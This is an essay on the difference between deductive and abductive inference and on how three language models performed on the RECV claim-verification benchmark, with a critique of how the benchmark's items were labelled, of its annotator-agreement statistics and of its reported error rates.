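# Deductive and abductive reasoning in language models: error rates and failure modes

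## Deduction, abduction and checking a claim against evidence

Deduction is inference in which the conclusion must be true if the premises are true. Abduction is inference from an observation to the hypothesis that would best explain it, and that hypothesis may be false. A mathematician who proves a theorem reasons deductively. A doctor who diagnoses measles from a rash and a fever reasons abductively, and other illnesses could have caused the same symptoms.

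A language model that checks facts receives a claim and a piece of evidence and decides whether the evidence supports the claim. This takes deduction when the evidence settles the matter, and abduction when the evidence only makes the claim likely. *Assessing the Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (Dougrez-Lewis, Akhter and colleagues, 2024) introduces RECV, a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with reference answers) built around this difference. The three commercial models tested had much higher error rates on the abductive items. This gap may reflect the models or the test, depending largely on what the two kinds of inference demand.

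### Validity and soundness

A deductive argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example of a valid but unsound argument: every toaster is made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so every toaster is a time-travel device. Both premises are false, but if they were true, the conclusion would have to be true as well.

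On the dominant view, an argument's validity depends only on its form. If letters replace the toasters and the gold, the argument becomes "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C", which holds for any A, B and C. The everyday argument "Juan is a bachelor, so he is not married" seems certain, but its surface form is not valid, and logicians usually repair it by adding the unstated premise that no bachelor is married. Evidence in news articles and encyclopedias regularly leaves out such premises, so it is often unclear whether a given step is strictly deductive.

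An invalid argument can have a true conclusion, so a correct answer is weak evidence of correct reasoning. Deduction is also monotonic, meaning that if a conclusion follows from some premises, it still follows when more are added.

### Abduction as a deduction turned around

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce used beans to illustrate the contrast between deduction and abduction in his August 1878 article *Deduction, Induction, and Hypothesis*. He imagines entering a room that contains several bags of beans and, on a table, a handful of white beans. He finds that one bag holds only white beans and guesses that the handful came from it. Peirce called this kind of inference "hypothesis" at the time and only later "abduction".

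| | Deduction | Abduction |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Every bean in this bag is white | Every bean in this bag is white |
| Second premise | These beans came out of this bag | These beans are white |
| Conclusion | These beans are white | These beans came out of this bag |

Abduction keeps the rule from the deduction but swaps the second premise, called the minor premise, with the conclusion. In conditional form, the abduction is "if the beans came from this bag, they are white; they are white; so they came from this bag." This pattern (if P then Q; Q; therefore P) is a well-known fallacy called affirming the consequent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more obvious example: all basketballs are round, the Earth is round, therefore the Earth is a basketball.

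Peirce later gave abduction a schema of its own, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* reproduces. Someone observes a surprising fact, C. If a hypothesis, A, were true, C would be unsurprising. The observer therefore has grounds to suspect that A is true. This conclusion is weaker than "A is true", which keeps the schema from being a plain fallacy.

The strength of the suspicion should depend on how easily C could have come about without A. In one of Peirce's examples, an anonymous note is written on a torn piece of paper. Searchers find another torn piece in a suspect's desk, and the two edges match in every irregularity. Torn edges almost never match by accident, so people who reason this way will seldom go wrong.

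Suppose the handful is five beans drawn at random from one of three equally likely bags, only one of which is all white. If the other two bags are half white, each had a 1 in 32 chance of yielding five white beans. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on evidence, then gives the all-white bag a probability of 1/(1 + 1/32 + 1/32), or about 94%. If the other two bags are nine-tenths white, each had a 59% chance of yielding the same handful, and the probability of the all-white bag drops to about 46%. The argument has the same form in both cases, and the all-white bag is still the best single explanation in the second, since the others are at 27% each, but the beans more likely came from one of the other two bags.

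Abduction can be reasonable without being valid. It is ampliative, meaning that its conclusion contains something the premises do not, which is why it is useful. Deduction only draws out what the premises already contain. Because abduction goes beyond its premises, it is also defeasible, meaning that new information can overturn its conclusion. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), Tim and Harry ended their friendship in a terrible row, and someone has now seen them jogging together. The natural conclusion is that they have made up. Then it emerges that they are former business partners who still have money matters to discuss. The conclusion is no longer well supported, although every original premise is still true, which cannot happen with a valid deduction.

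Like abduction, induction reaches conclusions that go beyond its premises and that new evidence can overturn. But it relies only on observed frequencies, as when someone repeatedly draws white beans from a bag and concludes that all the beans in it are white. Abduction relies on what would explain the observation, whether or not any frequencies are available.

### Why there is usually more than one explanation

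Work on abduction in logic and computer science often replaces "would explain" with a formal condition. Write T for the background theory, O for the observation and H for the hypothesis. H counts as an explanation of O if

1. T ∪ {H} ⊨ O: the theory and the hypothesis together entail the observation;
2. T ∪ {H} is consistent: the hypothesis does not contradict the theory.

The second clause is there because a contradiction entails everything. Without it, any hypothesis at odds with the theory would "explain" every observation whatever.

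Many hypotheses usually entail the same observation. A theory of wet lawns will contain a rule for rain, another for sprinklers and perhaps one for burst pipes, and each gives a candidate explanation. Adding irrelevant premises produces more candidates, because if "it rained" entails the wet lawn, so does "it rained and the neighbour owns a cat". Researchers therefore often require an explanation to be minimal, with no unnecessary premises. This excludes the hypothesis about the cat, but rain and sprinklers both remain candidates. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made a similar objection to Peirce in 1958, arguing that if infinitely many hypotheses can account for a fact, accounting for it is not enough to make a hypothesis at all trustworthy. One reply, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a hypothesis can entail a fact without explaining it satisfactorily, and only a handful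 may explain it satisfactorily.

The formal condition is also too strict for much everyday reasoning. For example, Tim and Harry being friends again does not entail that they go jogging. The condition suits logic puzzles, where all the rules are given, much better than news stories.

### Inference to the best explanation

Gilbert Harman's 1965 paper gave abduction the name most philosophers now use, inference to the best explanation. On Harman's account, a person may infer a hypothesis when it would explain the evidence better than any rival would, but must first be able to reject the rivals. Harman briefly suggests judging explanations by their simplicity, their plausibility, how much they explain and how ad hoc they are. The book chapter *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation* points out that none of these criteria has a definition or a weight. It also distinguishes abduction from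 warranted abduction. People often leap to an explanation without considering any rivals, which is still abduction, but they may not yet be entitled to the conclusion.

In *Inference to the Best Explanation*, Peter Lipton (2000) adds the condition that we should infer the best available explanation only if it is good enough. The bean example with the 46% bag shows why this condition is needed. Lipton also distinguishes the likeliest explanation from the "loveliest", the one that would give the most understanding if it were correct. For example, the claim that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power" is very likely true but explains almost nothing. Lipton thinks scientists use loveliness as a guide to likeliness. For someone checking a fact, simplicity and scope matter only as far as they indicate how likely an explanation is.

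Lipton later split abductive inference into two stages, and *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of abduction in language models, adopts the division. In hypothesis generation, the reasoner produces candidate explanations, either by recalling familiar patterns or by inventing new ones. In hypothesis selection, the reasoner compares the candidates and settles on one. Peirce's writings lean towards generation and Harman's paper is about selection, which partly explains why researchers now use "abduction" for quite different tests. In some, the model writes an explanation from scratch, while in others it chooses one from a list.

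Generating explanations and choosing among them can fail separately. Bas van Fraassen, a critic of inference to the best explanation, pointed out that the chosen explanation may be only "the best of a bad lot". If the true explanation is not on the list, even the most careful comparison will end in a false conclusion. A model that chooses well from a given list may therefore do badly when it has to produce the list itself.

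### Claim verification

Claim verification, or fact verification, is the task of deciding whether given evidence supports or refutes a claim. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) introduced an early large dataset for this task. Annotators wrote its 185,445 claims by altering sentences from Wikipedia. Annotators then labeled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", and for the first two labels they also recorded the sentences that justified the verdict.

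Thorne and colleagues gave these annotators a looser standard than logical entailment, which was whether the chosen sentences alone gave them "strong reason to believe" that the claim was true. But they also told the annotators to err on the side of caution. For example, if a sentence described Shakira as a Colombian singer, the instructed verdict on "Shakira is Canadian" was not enough information, because a person can hold two citizenships. These two instructions are in tension, and how much support is enough remains disputed.

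The terms of logic apply fairly well to checking a claim against evidence. When a verdict needs deduction, the evidence supplies the premises, and the claim or its denial is the conclusion. When it needs abduction, the evidence is the observation, and the claim is the hypothesis or something that follows from it. RECV defines the terms similarly, with abduction as the most plausible conclusion from partial evidence.

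Take an invented claim: *the Marlow ferry did not sail on 3 March.*

Suppose the claim is that the Marlow ferry did not sail on 3 March, and the evidence reads, "The harbour log, which lists every sailing, shows none by the Marlow ferry on 3 March." If the ferry had sailed, the log would list it. The log does not list it, so the ferry did not sail. The argument is valid, so the verdict is "supported", and only a reason to doubt the evidence could overturn it. If the log had shown the ferry departing at 14:10 that day, the verdict would have been "refuted", also by deduction.

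Now suppose the evidence reads "Forecasters issued a gale warning for 3 March, and the ferry company refunded every ticket for that day." The company refunds everyone when it cancels a sailing, so a cancellation would explain the refunds. But inferring a cancellation from the refunds is affirming the consequent, and other explanations are possible. The ferry may have sailed hours late and the company refunded passengers as an apology, or it may have carried only freight. The gale warning favours a cancellation, and most readers would probably believe the claim. They would be less sure if the evidence added that the company also refunds tickets whenever a ferry leaves two hours late. A lenient annotator would mark the claim "supported" and a strict one would mark it "not enough information". If the evidence were only that the company bought the ferry in 1988, both would choose "not enough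 information".

Removing "which lists every sailing" from the first piece of evidence is enough to make the reasoning abductive, because a clerk might have forgotten an entry. A reader who assumes that harbour logs are complete will not notice the change.

A model can return its verdict alone or with a written explanation, called a rationale. Chain of thought means prompting a model to write out reasoning steps before it answers, either by putting worked examples in the prompt or by telling it to reason step by step. Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues tried both methods, as well as a setting where the models gave only a verdict. For the harbour log, a good chain of thought is two lines long. For the refunds, it has to list the reasons a company might refund a day's tickets and judge which of them best fits a day with a gale warning. If the model correctly notes that the evidence never mentions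 a cancellation but stops there, it will probably reach a different verdict.

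## How claim-evidence pairs are labelled deductive or abductive

Each claim-evidence pair in RECV has a verdict (supported or refuted) and a reasoning label (deductive or abductive). Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues took the verdicts from existing datasets, then had human annotators read each pair and decide whether reaching its verdict took deduction or abduction. If the annotators choose the wrong reasoning label, any mistake a model makes on that pair counts towards the wrong error rate.

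The labels first appeared in a smaller study, an earlier version of the paper titled *Assessing the Reasoning Abilities of ChatGPT in the Context of Claim Verification* (Dougrez-Lewis, Akhter and colleagues, 2024). It tested GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 on claims written from Wikipedia articles and on rumours that had circulated on Twitter. Two annotators labelled the reasoning behind 107 claims and rumours that were either true or false. Only 3 of the 57 Wikipedia claims and 8 of the 50 rumours needed abduction. With only eight abductive rumours, one changed answer moves the error rate by 12.5 percentage points, so a more reliable comparison needed many more examples.

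### What the labels mean

In the earlier version, a reader gets from evidence to verdict in steps called hops, each of which derives new information by reasoning. Deriving something new from a word's meaning or from common sense is a hop, but the background knowledge itself is not. Each hop is deductive, abductive or inductive, and in the results a pair counts as abductive if any of its hops is abductive. That seems right, since one uncertain step in a chain of inferences makes the conclusion uncertain.

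The main text of the earlier version defines deduction more loosely than the appendix does. There, a conclusion is valid if it "reasonably follows" from the premises, whereas the appendix uses the textbook condition that true premises guarantee a true conclusion. Many conclusions that a newspaper reader would readily accept meet only the looser definition.

The RECV paper also describes deduction in terms of a premise P and a conclusion Q, but it makes the claim P and the evidence Q. Claim verification goes the other way, from the evidence to the claim. Taken literally, the paper's description requires the evidence to follow from the claim, which is close to the relation between hypothesis and observation in the formal account of abduction. The harbour log example from the previous section would not count as deductive under this description, because a ferry's staying in port does not entail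 that anyone kept a log. The reversal is probably a slip, since the paper's worked examples go from evidence to claim. The direction makes no difference where the claim and the evidence are paraphrases of each other.

For abduction, Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues adopt one of three formal accounts in a 1993 overview by Gabriele Paul. They passed over the logic-based account, with its entailment condition, in favour of the set-cover account, which has three ingredients:

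- φ, a finite set of hypotheses;
- σ, a set of observations;
- ε, a mapping that gives, for any group of hypotheses, the observations which that group accounts for.

A problem consists of some observations σ′, drawn from σ, that need explaining. A group of hypotheses solves the problem if it accounts for, or "covers", every observation in σ′.

In the ferry example, the observations are the refunded tickets and the gale warning. The hypotheses might be that a gale kept the ferry in port, that the ferry sailed hours late, and that it carried only freight. All three account for the refunds, but only the gale also accounts for the warning, so only that hypothesis covers both observations. If the refunds were the only evidence, coverage would give no reason to prefer one hypothesis over the others.

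The set-cover account is less strict than the logic-based one, because ε can record any judgement that one thing would account for another. But, like Harman's criteria, it provides no measure of which explanation is best. It also had little visible role in the labelling, since the annotation guidelines reproduced in the paper include no instruction to list hypotheses or work out what each one covers.

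### Choosing 1,500 pairs

Before building RECV, the researchers ran a pilot on 90 pairs to see which kinds of reasoning claim verification involves. They found only deduction and abduction, so they restricted the benchmark to these two. They suggest that datasets on other subjects, such as the biomedical dataset COVID-Fact, could contain inductive cases.

The number of inductive cases depends partly on how one classifies them. The paper illustrates induction with the claim that injecting or drinking bleach is good for killing the COVID-19 virus. The evidence is three statements: bleach can harm the skin, it disinfects surfaces but people should not use it on their bodies, and "these products cannot kill viruses inside the body." The researchers describe the refutation as an inductive generalization, but the last statement directly contradicts the claim, so a reader who relied on it would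 need only deduction.

RECV draws on three existing datasets, which the researchers regard as increasingly complex.

| Dataset | Claims | Evidence | Size of the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC | Statements based on real and synthetic edits to Wikipedia | Wikipedia text | About 450,000 pairs |
| CLIMATE-FEVER | Real claims about climate change, found through Google | Several Wikipedia sentences per claim | About 1,500 claims |
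| PHEMEPlus | Social media rumours about five news events | News articles retrieved from the web | Not stated |

All three sources include a verdict for claims that the evidence does not settle, and RECV leaves those claims out. The earlier version explains that when the evidence leads to no verdict, there is no reasoning path to label. Every remaining pair therefore has a definite verdict, even if the evidence makes the claim only somewhat likely, and the prompts tell models to answer either "supports" or "refutes". A cautious reader of the ferry refunds example might prefer "not enough information", but the prompts don't allow that answer.

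Sampling at random from the three sources would probably have produced few abductive pairs, as the earlier collections did. The researchers therefore used automatic measures of how similar a claim is to its evidence. They looked at how the scores were distributed and set a separate filter for each kind of reasoning:

- **Abductive candidates:** cosine similarity of at least 0.35 and BERTScore of at most 0.25.
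- **Deductive candidates:** cosine similarity of at least 0.36 and BLEURT above 0.15.

Cosine similarity compares whole texts. A model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the score is high when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. BERTScore matches each word in one text with the word in the other whose meaning in context is closest. BLEURT is a model trained to predict human ratings of how well one sentence conveys the meaning of another.

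Both filters require the claim and the evidence to be about roughly the same subject. An abductive candidate must also match poorly word by word, while a deductive candidate must have evidence that comes fairly close to restating the claim. This is sensible because evidence that restates a claim usually settles it. But the filters don't define the two kinds of reasoning, and they overlap. For example, a pair with a cosine similarity of 0.4, a BERTScore of 0.2 and a BLEURT score of 0.2 passes both.

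They also miss some abductive pairs. Removing "which lists every sailing" from the harbour log evidence makes the inference abductive but would hardly change a word-matching score. RECV's abductive items are therefore likely to be those where the claim and evidence differ most in wording, which may partly explain the gap in error rates.

The finished benchmark has 1,500 pairs, about 165 (11%) of which are abductive. The six groups formed by dataset and verdict average fewer than 30 abductive pairs each, so figures for any one group are imprecise. The 11% is also a poor estimate of how often fact-checkers need abduction in practice, because the filters influenced which pairs the annotators saw and many claims that call for a guess may have been among the unverified ones.

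### What the annotators did

Nine people labelled the pairs, three for each dataset. An annotator read a claim, its evidence and the verdict, chose "deductive" or "abductive", and wrote a short rationale. The instructions were to choose the type of reasoning "you think was necessary" to infer the verdict, with eight worked examples for each dataset.

Showing annotators the verdict can bias their labels in either direction. A person who already knows the answer may find the step towards it more certain than it is, and label a guess as a deduction. But an annotator who thinks the evidence fails to establish the verdict has no way to record this, and would naturally choose "abductive" because the pair plainly isn't deductive. Pairs with thin evidence or a doubtful verdict would then end up among the abductive items. The number of such pairs is unclear, but 20 would be 12% of the roughly 165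 abductive items.

### How far the annotators agreed

The researchers measured agreement with Bennett's S, a statistic that compares how often two people agree with how often they would agree by chance. Its formula is

S = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

where Aₒ is the share of items on which the two agree and Aₑ is the share expected by chance. S is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. To find Aₑ, it assumes that a person who labels at random uses every label equally often. With two labels Aₑ is 0.5, so S is simply 2Aₒ − 1.

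RECV's average agreement scores are 0.75 for VitaminC, 0.56 for CLIMATE-FEVER and 0.67 for PHEMEPlus. These correspond to two annotators choosing the same label for about 87.5%, 78% and 83.5% of pairs, respectively.

One label is much more common than the other, which makes high percentages like these easy to reach. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio give an example with 95% of items in one category and 5% in another. Two people who assign labels at random in these proportions will agree on 90.5% of items, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance. They call the agreement coefficient S "problematic in many respects", partly because adding categories that nobody uses raises the score.

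Suppose two annotators each mark 11 of 100 pairs as abductive and never choose the same pair. They disagree on 22 pairs and agree on 78, so their S is 0.56, which is CLIMATE-FEVER's score. If each instead marks 20 pairs as abductive, the same score means that they both mark 9 of the same pairs.

| Dataset | Bennett's S | Plain agreement | Abductive pairs in common, if each annotator marks 11 in 100 | Abductive pairs in common, if each marks 20 in 100 |
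|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC | 0.75 | 87.5% | about 5 | about 14 |
| CLIMATE-FEVER | 0.56 | 78% | 0 | 9 |
| PHEMEPlus | 0.67 | 83.5% | about 3 | about 12 |

The 11% is an average over all of RECV, and annotators may have used the abductive label more often in some datasets than in others. They seem likely to have used it more often in CLIMATE-FEVER, since otherwise they would not have agreed on a single abductive pair there. Even so, agreement about which pairs are abductive is probably well below what the S scores suggest.

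The usual alternatives to S, such as Scott's π, estimate chance agreement from how often annotators use each label. If annotators mark 20% of pairs as abductive, π is 0.61 for VitaminC, 0.48 for PHEMEPlus and 0.31 for CLIMATE-FEVER. All three are below 0.67, a commonly accepted threshold for such statistics. If the share is 11%, all three values are lower, and the one for CLIMATE-FEVER is negative.

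In the earlier version, the researchers chose S over Cohen's kappa, a close relative of π, because the labels were so unbalanced. With very unbalanced labels, kappa and π can be low even when annotators disagree on only a handful of items. S avoids this by ignoring the imbalance. But agreement on the rarer label matters most in this benchmark, because every conclusion about abduction rests on that label.

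High agreement between annotators would not prove the labels correct. Artstein and Poesio point out that two observers can share the same prejudice, and annotators who learn from the same eight examples will pick up the same habits from them.

### Clear cases and doubtful ones

The line is clear when the evidence restates or flatly contradicts the claim. Several of the paper's own examples are harder to place.

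One claim is about Dammartin-en-Goële, the French town where police surrounded the Charlie Hebdo gunmen in January 2015. It reads "Schools closed, Dammartin-en-Goele residents told to stay indoors, town 'like warzone'". According to the evidence, schools went into lockdown and the town asked residents to stay in their houses. The researchers label the pair deductive and the claim true.

The part about residents is a clear deduction, if being appealed to counts as being told. The part about schools is less clear, because a school in lockdown may still have pupils inside, unlike a closed one. Nothing in the evidence corresponds to "like warzone", and the accompanying explanation does not discuss it. An annotator could reasonably ignore the phrase as exaggeration and label the pair deductive. An annotator who took it as part of the claim would have to infer the state of the town from the lockdown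 and the appeal, which is abduction.

The earlier version has an abductive example with a similar gap. It concerns the siege of a Sydney café in December 2014, and the claim is that the city's airspace was not closed and that police did not arrest a second suspect. The evidence describes one gunman, Man Haron Monis, and mentions no one else. The researchers infer that Monis was acting alone and label the inference abductive. The label fits, because a news report can omit an arrest. But the evidence does not mention airspace, and the explanation does not address that part of the claim, just as the explanation for Dammartin does not address "warzone". The Dammartin example is nevertheless labelled deductive and the Sydney one abductive, so the annotators' labels must depend on which part of a claim they regard as central.

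The label can also depend on which part of the evidence a reader uses, as in an example about the Germanwings crash of March 2015. The claim is that the black box recording "shows a pilot was locked out" of the cockpit before the plane hit the French Alps. The evidence includes an official's description of a pilot knocking lightly on the cockpit door and then pounding on it. The researchers analyse this as two hops: an abduction from the pounding to the lockout, and then a deduction from the lockout to the claim. The pounding has other possible explanations, such as the pilot trying to rouse a colleague who had collapsed, although that pilot would then be locked out as well.

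But the evidence in the paper's sample prompt also contains a headline reporting, citing an investigator, that a pilot was locked out. A reader who starts from the headline does not need the abduction. The only remaining question is whether the investigator is reliable, and claim verification normally takes the evidence as given. Under the guidelines, the label depends on which type of reasoning was necessary, so "deductive" appears to be the better label for the pair as a whole.

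Annotators of CLIMATE-FEVER trained on an example that is meant to be plainly deductive. The claim is "Climate change isn't increasing extreme weather damage costs", and the verdict is "refuted". The evidence includes statements that losses from extreme weather have risen rapidly since the 1970s and that global warming makes extreme weather more probable. The rationale is that the rising costs explicitly contradict the claim. However, costs could also have risen because people built more, and more expensively, in places exposed to storms and floods. Attributing the rise to climate change is an inference to a cause, even if well supported, and a strict annotator would call it abductive.

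These annotators learned about abduction from an example in which the claim "Pluto's climate change over the last 14 years is likely a seasonal event" has the verdict "supported", although none of the four evidence sentences mentions Pluto. Three are about Neptune: its long orbit gives it seasons that last forty years, it goes through seasonal changes similar to Earth's, and its atmospheric temperatures vary strongly with the seasons. The fourth is a general statement that each planet has seasons. According to the rationale, Pluto used to count as a planet and so probably resembles Neptune, and since its orbit is even longer, its seasons probably last more than ten years.

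This is an argument by analogy. The paper's appendix defines analogical reasoning separately: two things share several properties, one of them has a further property, so the other probably has it too. The earlier version dismissed this kind of reasoning as unlikely to occur in rumour verification. With only two labels to choose from, an annotator who recognized the analogy would still have had to mark the pair abductive, because it isn't a deduction. The sentence about every planet doesn't make it one, because Pluto is no longer classed as a planet, and having seasons would not show that they caused this particular change.

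There is a better case for the abductive label than the one in the rationale. The claim contains an observation, that Pluto's climate has changed, and a possible explanation, that the seasons caused the change. Inference to the best explanation would involve comparing this explanation with rivals, such as a change in the Sun's output. The evidence makes the seasonal explanation plausible but offers no rival to compare it with, so it is unclear whether "supported" is the right verdict. An annotator could therefore agree with the label but disagree with both the rationale and the verdict.

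## Error rates on deductive and abductive claims

Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues tested Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and GPT-4o on RECV's 1,500 claim-evidence pairs. On average across all prompting methods, the models gave the wrong verdict on about 15% of the deductive items and 41% of the abductive ones. GPT-4 came out in 2023 and the other two in 2024, so current models may do much better on both kinds of item.

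### Three models, fifteen settings

Each prompt gave the model a role suited to the dataset (fact checker for VitaminC, climate scientist for CLIMATE-FEVER, journalist for PHEMEPlus), then a claim and its evidence. The model could answer only "supports" or "refutes", so random guessing would be wrong about half the time on either kind of item.

The researchers asked each model for either a verdict alone or a one-sentence rationale followed by a verdict. The prompt contained no examples, a set of worked examples, or no examples plus the instruction "Let's think step by step". They used that instruction only when they asked for a rationale. This made two verdict-only settings and three rationale settings per model, or 15 settings in all.

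The table gives the mean error rate over the 15 settings, recomputed from the results for each setting, with the lowest and highest in brackets. The bottom row pools the three datasets, so each item counts equally.

| Dataset | Deductive items | Deductive error rate | Abductive items | Abductive error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC | 470 | 10.3% (8.3–13.6%) | 30 | 32.0% (23.3–40.0%) |
| CLIMATE-FEVER | 398 | 13.6% (8.8–22.6%) | 102 | 42.5% (20.6–57.8%) |
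| PHEMEPlus | 464 | 20.1% (18.3–23.5%) | 36 | 44.8% (38.9–52.8%) |
| All three | 1,332 | 14.7% | 168 | 41.1% |

The abductive error rate is higher than the deductive rate in all 45 comparisons (15 settings on each of three datasets), by about 11 to more than 40 percentage points. The three models have very similar error rates. Pooled over the datasets, Claude 3 Sonnet was wrong on 16% of deductive and 44% of abductive items, GPT-4 on 14% and 39%, and GPT-4o on 14% and 40%.

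Abductive items are much more common in CLIMATE-FEVER than in the other two datasets, but mixing easy and hard datasets does not explain the pooled gap. If the deductive items were spread over the datasets in the same proportions as the abductive ones, their pooled error rate would be 14.4%, almost unchanged.

### Recomputing the averages

For CLIMATE-FEVER, the February 2025 version of the paper gives average error rates "across all models and settings" of 15.58% for deductive items and 48.58% for abductive ones, but the 15 settings in its results table average 13.6% and 42.5%. For VitaminC and PHEMEPlus, the averages in the text are within 0.15 percentage points of those in the table.

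The figure of 15.58% is exactly the mean across the nine settings in which the models wrote a rationale. The six verdict-only settings seem to have been left out by mistake. They had lower error rates (10.5% on deductive items and 31.5% on abductive ones).

The abductive figure has a second problem, because the nine rationale settings average 49.8%, not 48.58%. The difference disappears if GPT-4's entry under the step-by-step prompt is changed from 57.84% to 47.06%, the entry directly above it in the results table. The 8.17-point advantage that the text reports for worked examples over the step-by-step prompt on these items is also correct only with 47.06%. So either the table contains a wrong entry or the text relies on one. Using 47.06% would lower the mean over all 15 settings only slightly, from 42.5% to 41.7%.

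Almost every error rate in the table corresponds to a whole number of errors out of the items in its group, as it should. VitaminC's rates fit 470 deductive and 30 abductive items, but the paper reports 471 and 29, so one pair probably changed labels at some point. One of Claude 3 Sonnet's CLIMATE-FEVER rates, 41.84%, is impossible with the group's 102 items but matches 41 out of 98, perhaps because four answers were unusable.

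The paper also reports macro F1, which averages performance on supported and refuted claims so that the more common verdict does not dominate. The best score on CLIMATE-FEVER is 0.92, for GPT-4o with worked examples and no rationale. But the error rates in the same row imply 62 wrong verdicts out of 500, and with 357 supported and 143 refuted claims, that many mistakes would limit macro F1 to at most about 0.86. The reported macro F1 is therefore not a sound basis for ranking the settings.

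The researchers conclude that the models did about three times worse on abductive items, and the recomputed averages are broadly consistent with this. The ratio is 3.1 for both VitaminC and CLIMATE-FEVER, 2.2 for PHEMEPlus and 2.8 for the pooled data.

### What 30 items can show

VitaminC has only 30 abductive items, and in a typical setting a model got 9 of them wrong. If someone collected another 30 items of the same kind, the count could easily be 6 or 13. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of underlying error rates that are reasonably compatible with the observed count. One standard formula, Wilson's, is

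(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of items and z is 1.96. With p = 0.3 and n = 30, this gives 0.32 ± 0.16, so the underlying rate could be anywhere from 17% to 48%.

The next table does the same for each dataset, using the number of errors in a typical setting. The last column gives the gap between the two rates, with its 95% interval.

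| Dataset | Deductive errors | Abductive errors | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC | 48 of 470: 10% (8–13%) | 9 of 30: 30% (17–48%) | 20 (6–38) |
| CLIMATE-FEVER | 54 of 398: 14% (11–17%) | 43 of 102: 42% (33–52%) | 29 (19–39) |
| PHEMEPlus | 93 of 464: 20% (17–24%) | 16 of 36: 44% (30–60%) | 24 (9–41) |

In all three datasets, the gap is too large to plausibly result from which items were included by chance. Its size is much less certain. On VitaminC and PHEMEPlus, it could be anywhere from below 10 points to nearly 40, so these data aren't enough to tell whether the gap differs between datasets.

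The 15 settings do not help much with this, because they all use the same 30 items. A confusing claim will probably confuse several models under several prompts, so averaging their results mostly counts the same mistake repeatedly.

The small samples matter most when comparing prompts or models on abductive items. On VitaminC, the best setting made 7 errors and the worst made 12. Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues report that GPT-4o improved by 10 points on these items when it wrote a rationale, which is a difference of three claims. On PHEMEPlus, they highlight a 13.89-point drop for GPT-4, which is five rumours out of 36. I would not read anything into either figure. On CLIMATE-FEVER, however, errors range from 21 to 59 out of 102, which is far too wide for chance, and most of the highest counts come from settings in which the models wrote rationales.

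The earlier version of the study had only seven abductive rumours from Twitter, excluding those that needed arithmetic. Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues found that GPT-4 misjudged four of them when the prompt had no examples, five with the step-by-step instruction and one with worked examples. This is weak evidence that worked examples help, because they have no consistent benefit on RECV, which has 24 times as many abductive items.

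The intervals are also valid only if the reasoning labels are right. In each dataset, all three annotators labelled the same 100 pairs and divided the other 400 among themselves, so about 80% of the pairs were labelled by one person. Random labelling mistakes would make the measured gap too small because they mix the two kinds of item. For example, if a quarter of the items labelled abductive needed only deduction, and the models made errors on them at the deductive rate, the error rate on the remaining items would be about 50%. If annotators did use "abductive" for pairs with doubtful verdicts, the measured gap would instead be too large.

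### Most errors are on deductive items

In an average setting, the models made about 265 errors on the 1,500 items. About 196, or 74%, were on deductive items. Abductive items make up 11% of the benchmark but accounted for 26% of the errors.

The models had a higher error rate on abductive claims than on deductive ones, but the number of errors of each type also matters for reducing a fact-checking system's total errors. If the models had been as accurate on abductive items as on deductive ones, they would have made about 44 fewer errors. Reducing the deductive errors by 23% would have had the same effect.

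How the errors divide depends on how many claims need abduction. Write q for the share of claims that do, A for the abductive error rate and D for the deductive one. The share of all errors that fall on abductive claims is

qA / (qA + (1 − q)D)

Abductive items account for more than half of all errors when their share of the dataset exceeds D / (A + D), where A and D are the error rates on abductive and deductive items. With the pooled rates of 41.1% for abductive items and 14.7% for deductive items, this threshold is about 26%. CLIMATE-FEVER is fairly close to the threshold, with 20% of its items abductive, and 45% of its errors are on those items. In VitaminC and PHEMEPlus, the figure is about 15%.

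RECV's share of 11% is partly a result of its filters, so it is weak evidence of the share in real fact-checking. That share might well exceed the 26% threshold for political claims about motives or causes, but almost certainly would not for claims about dates and places.

### The mix of verdicts

The abductive and deductive items also differ in how many of the claims are true. In CLIMATE-FEVER, 88 of the 102 abductive items (86%) are labeled "supported", compared with 68% of the deductive items. In the other two datasets, the abductive items contain fewer supported claims than the deductive ones.

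The mix of supported and refuted claims in a test set can affect error rates because a model may lean towards one answer. A model that tends to answer "refutes" when it is unsure will do badly on a set of mostly supported claims and well on a set of mostly refuted ones, whatever kind of reasoning the claims need.

A program that ignored the evidence and always answered "supports" would be wrong on 14 of the 102 abductive items in CLIMATE-FEVER (13.7%), while the best of the 15 settings was wrong on 21. On PHEMEPlus, the program would be wrong on 14 of 36 abductive items, the same as the best setting. On VitaminC, where most of the abductive claims are refuted, always answering "refutes" would give an error rate of 38%, slightly worse than the models' average of 32%. The models easily beat such programs on deductive items. On CLIMATE-FEVER's deductive items, for example, always answering "supports"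 would give an error rate of 32%, and the models averaged 14%.

The result is striking, but the comparison is a little unfair to the models. The program does well only because its designer knows which verdict is more common. On a set with equal numbers of supported and refuted claims, the program would be wrong half the time.

The abductive error rate on CLIMATE-FEVER mostly measures how often models reject claims that the reference verdict counts as supported. Only 14 of the abductive items are refuted claims, and an average setting made 43 errors, so at least 29 of those errors were supported claims that the model called refuted. In the worst settings, which made 59 errors, at least 45 of the 88 supported claims got the wrong verdict. Whether those rejections are mistakes depends on how much support partial evidence has to give.

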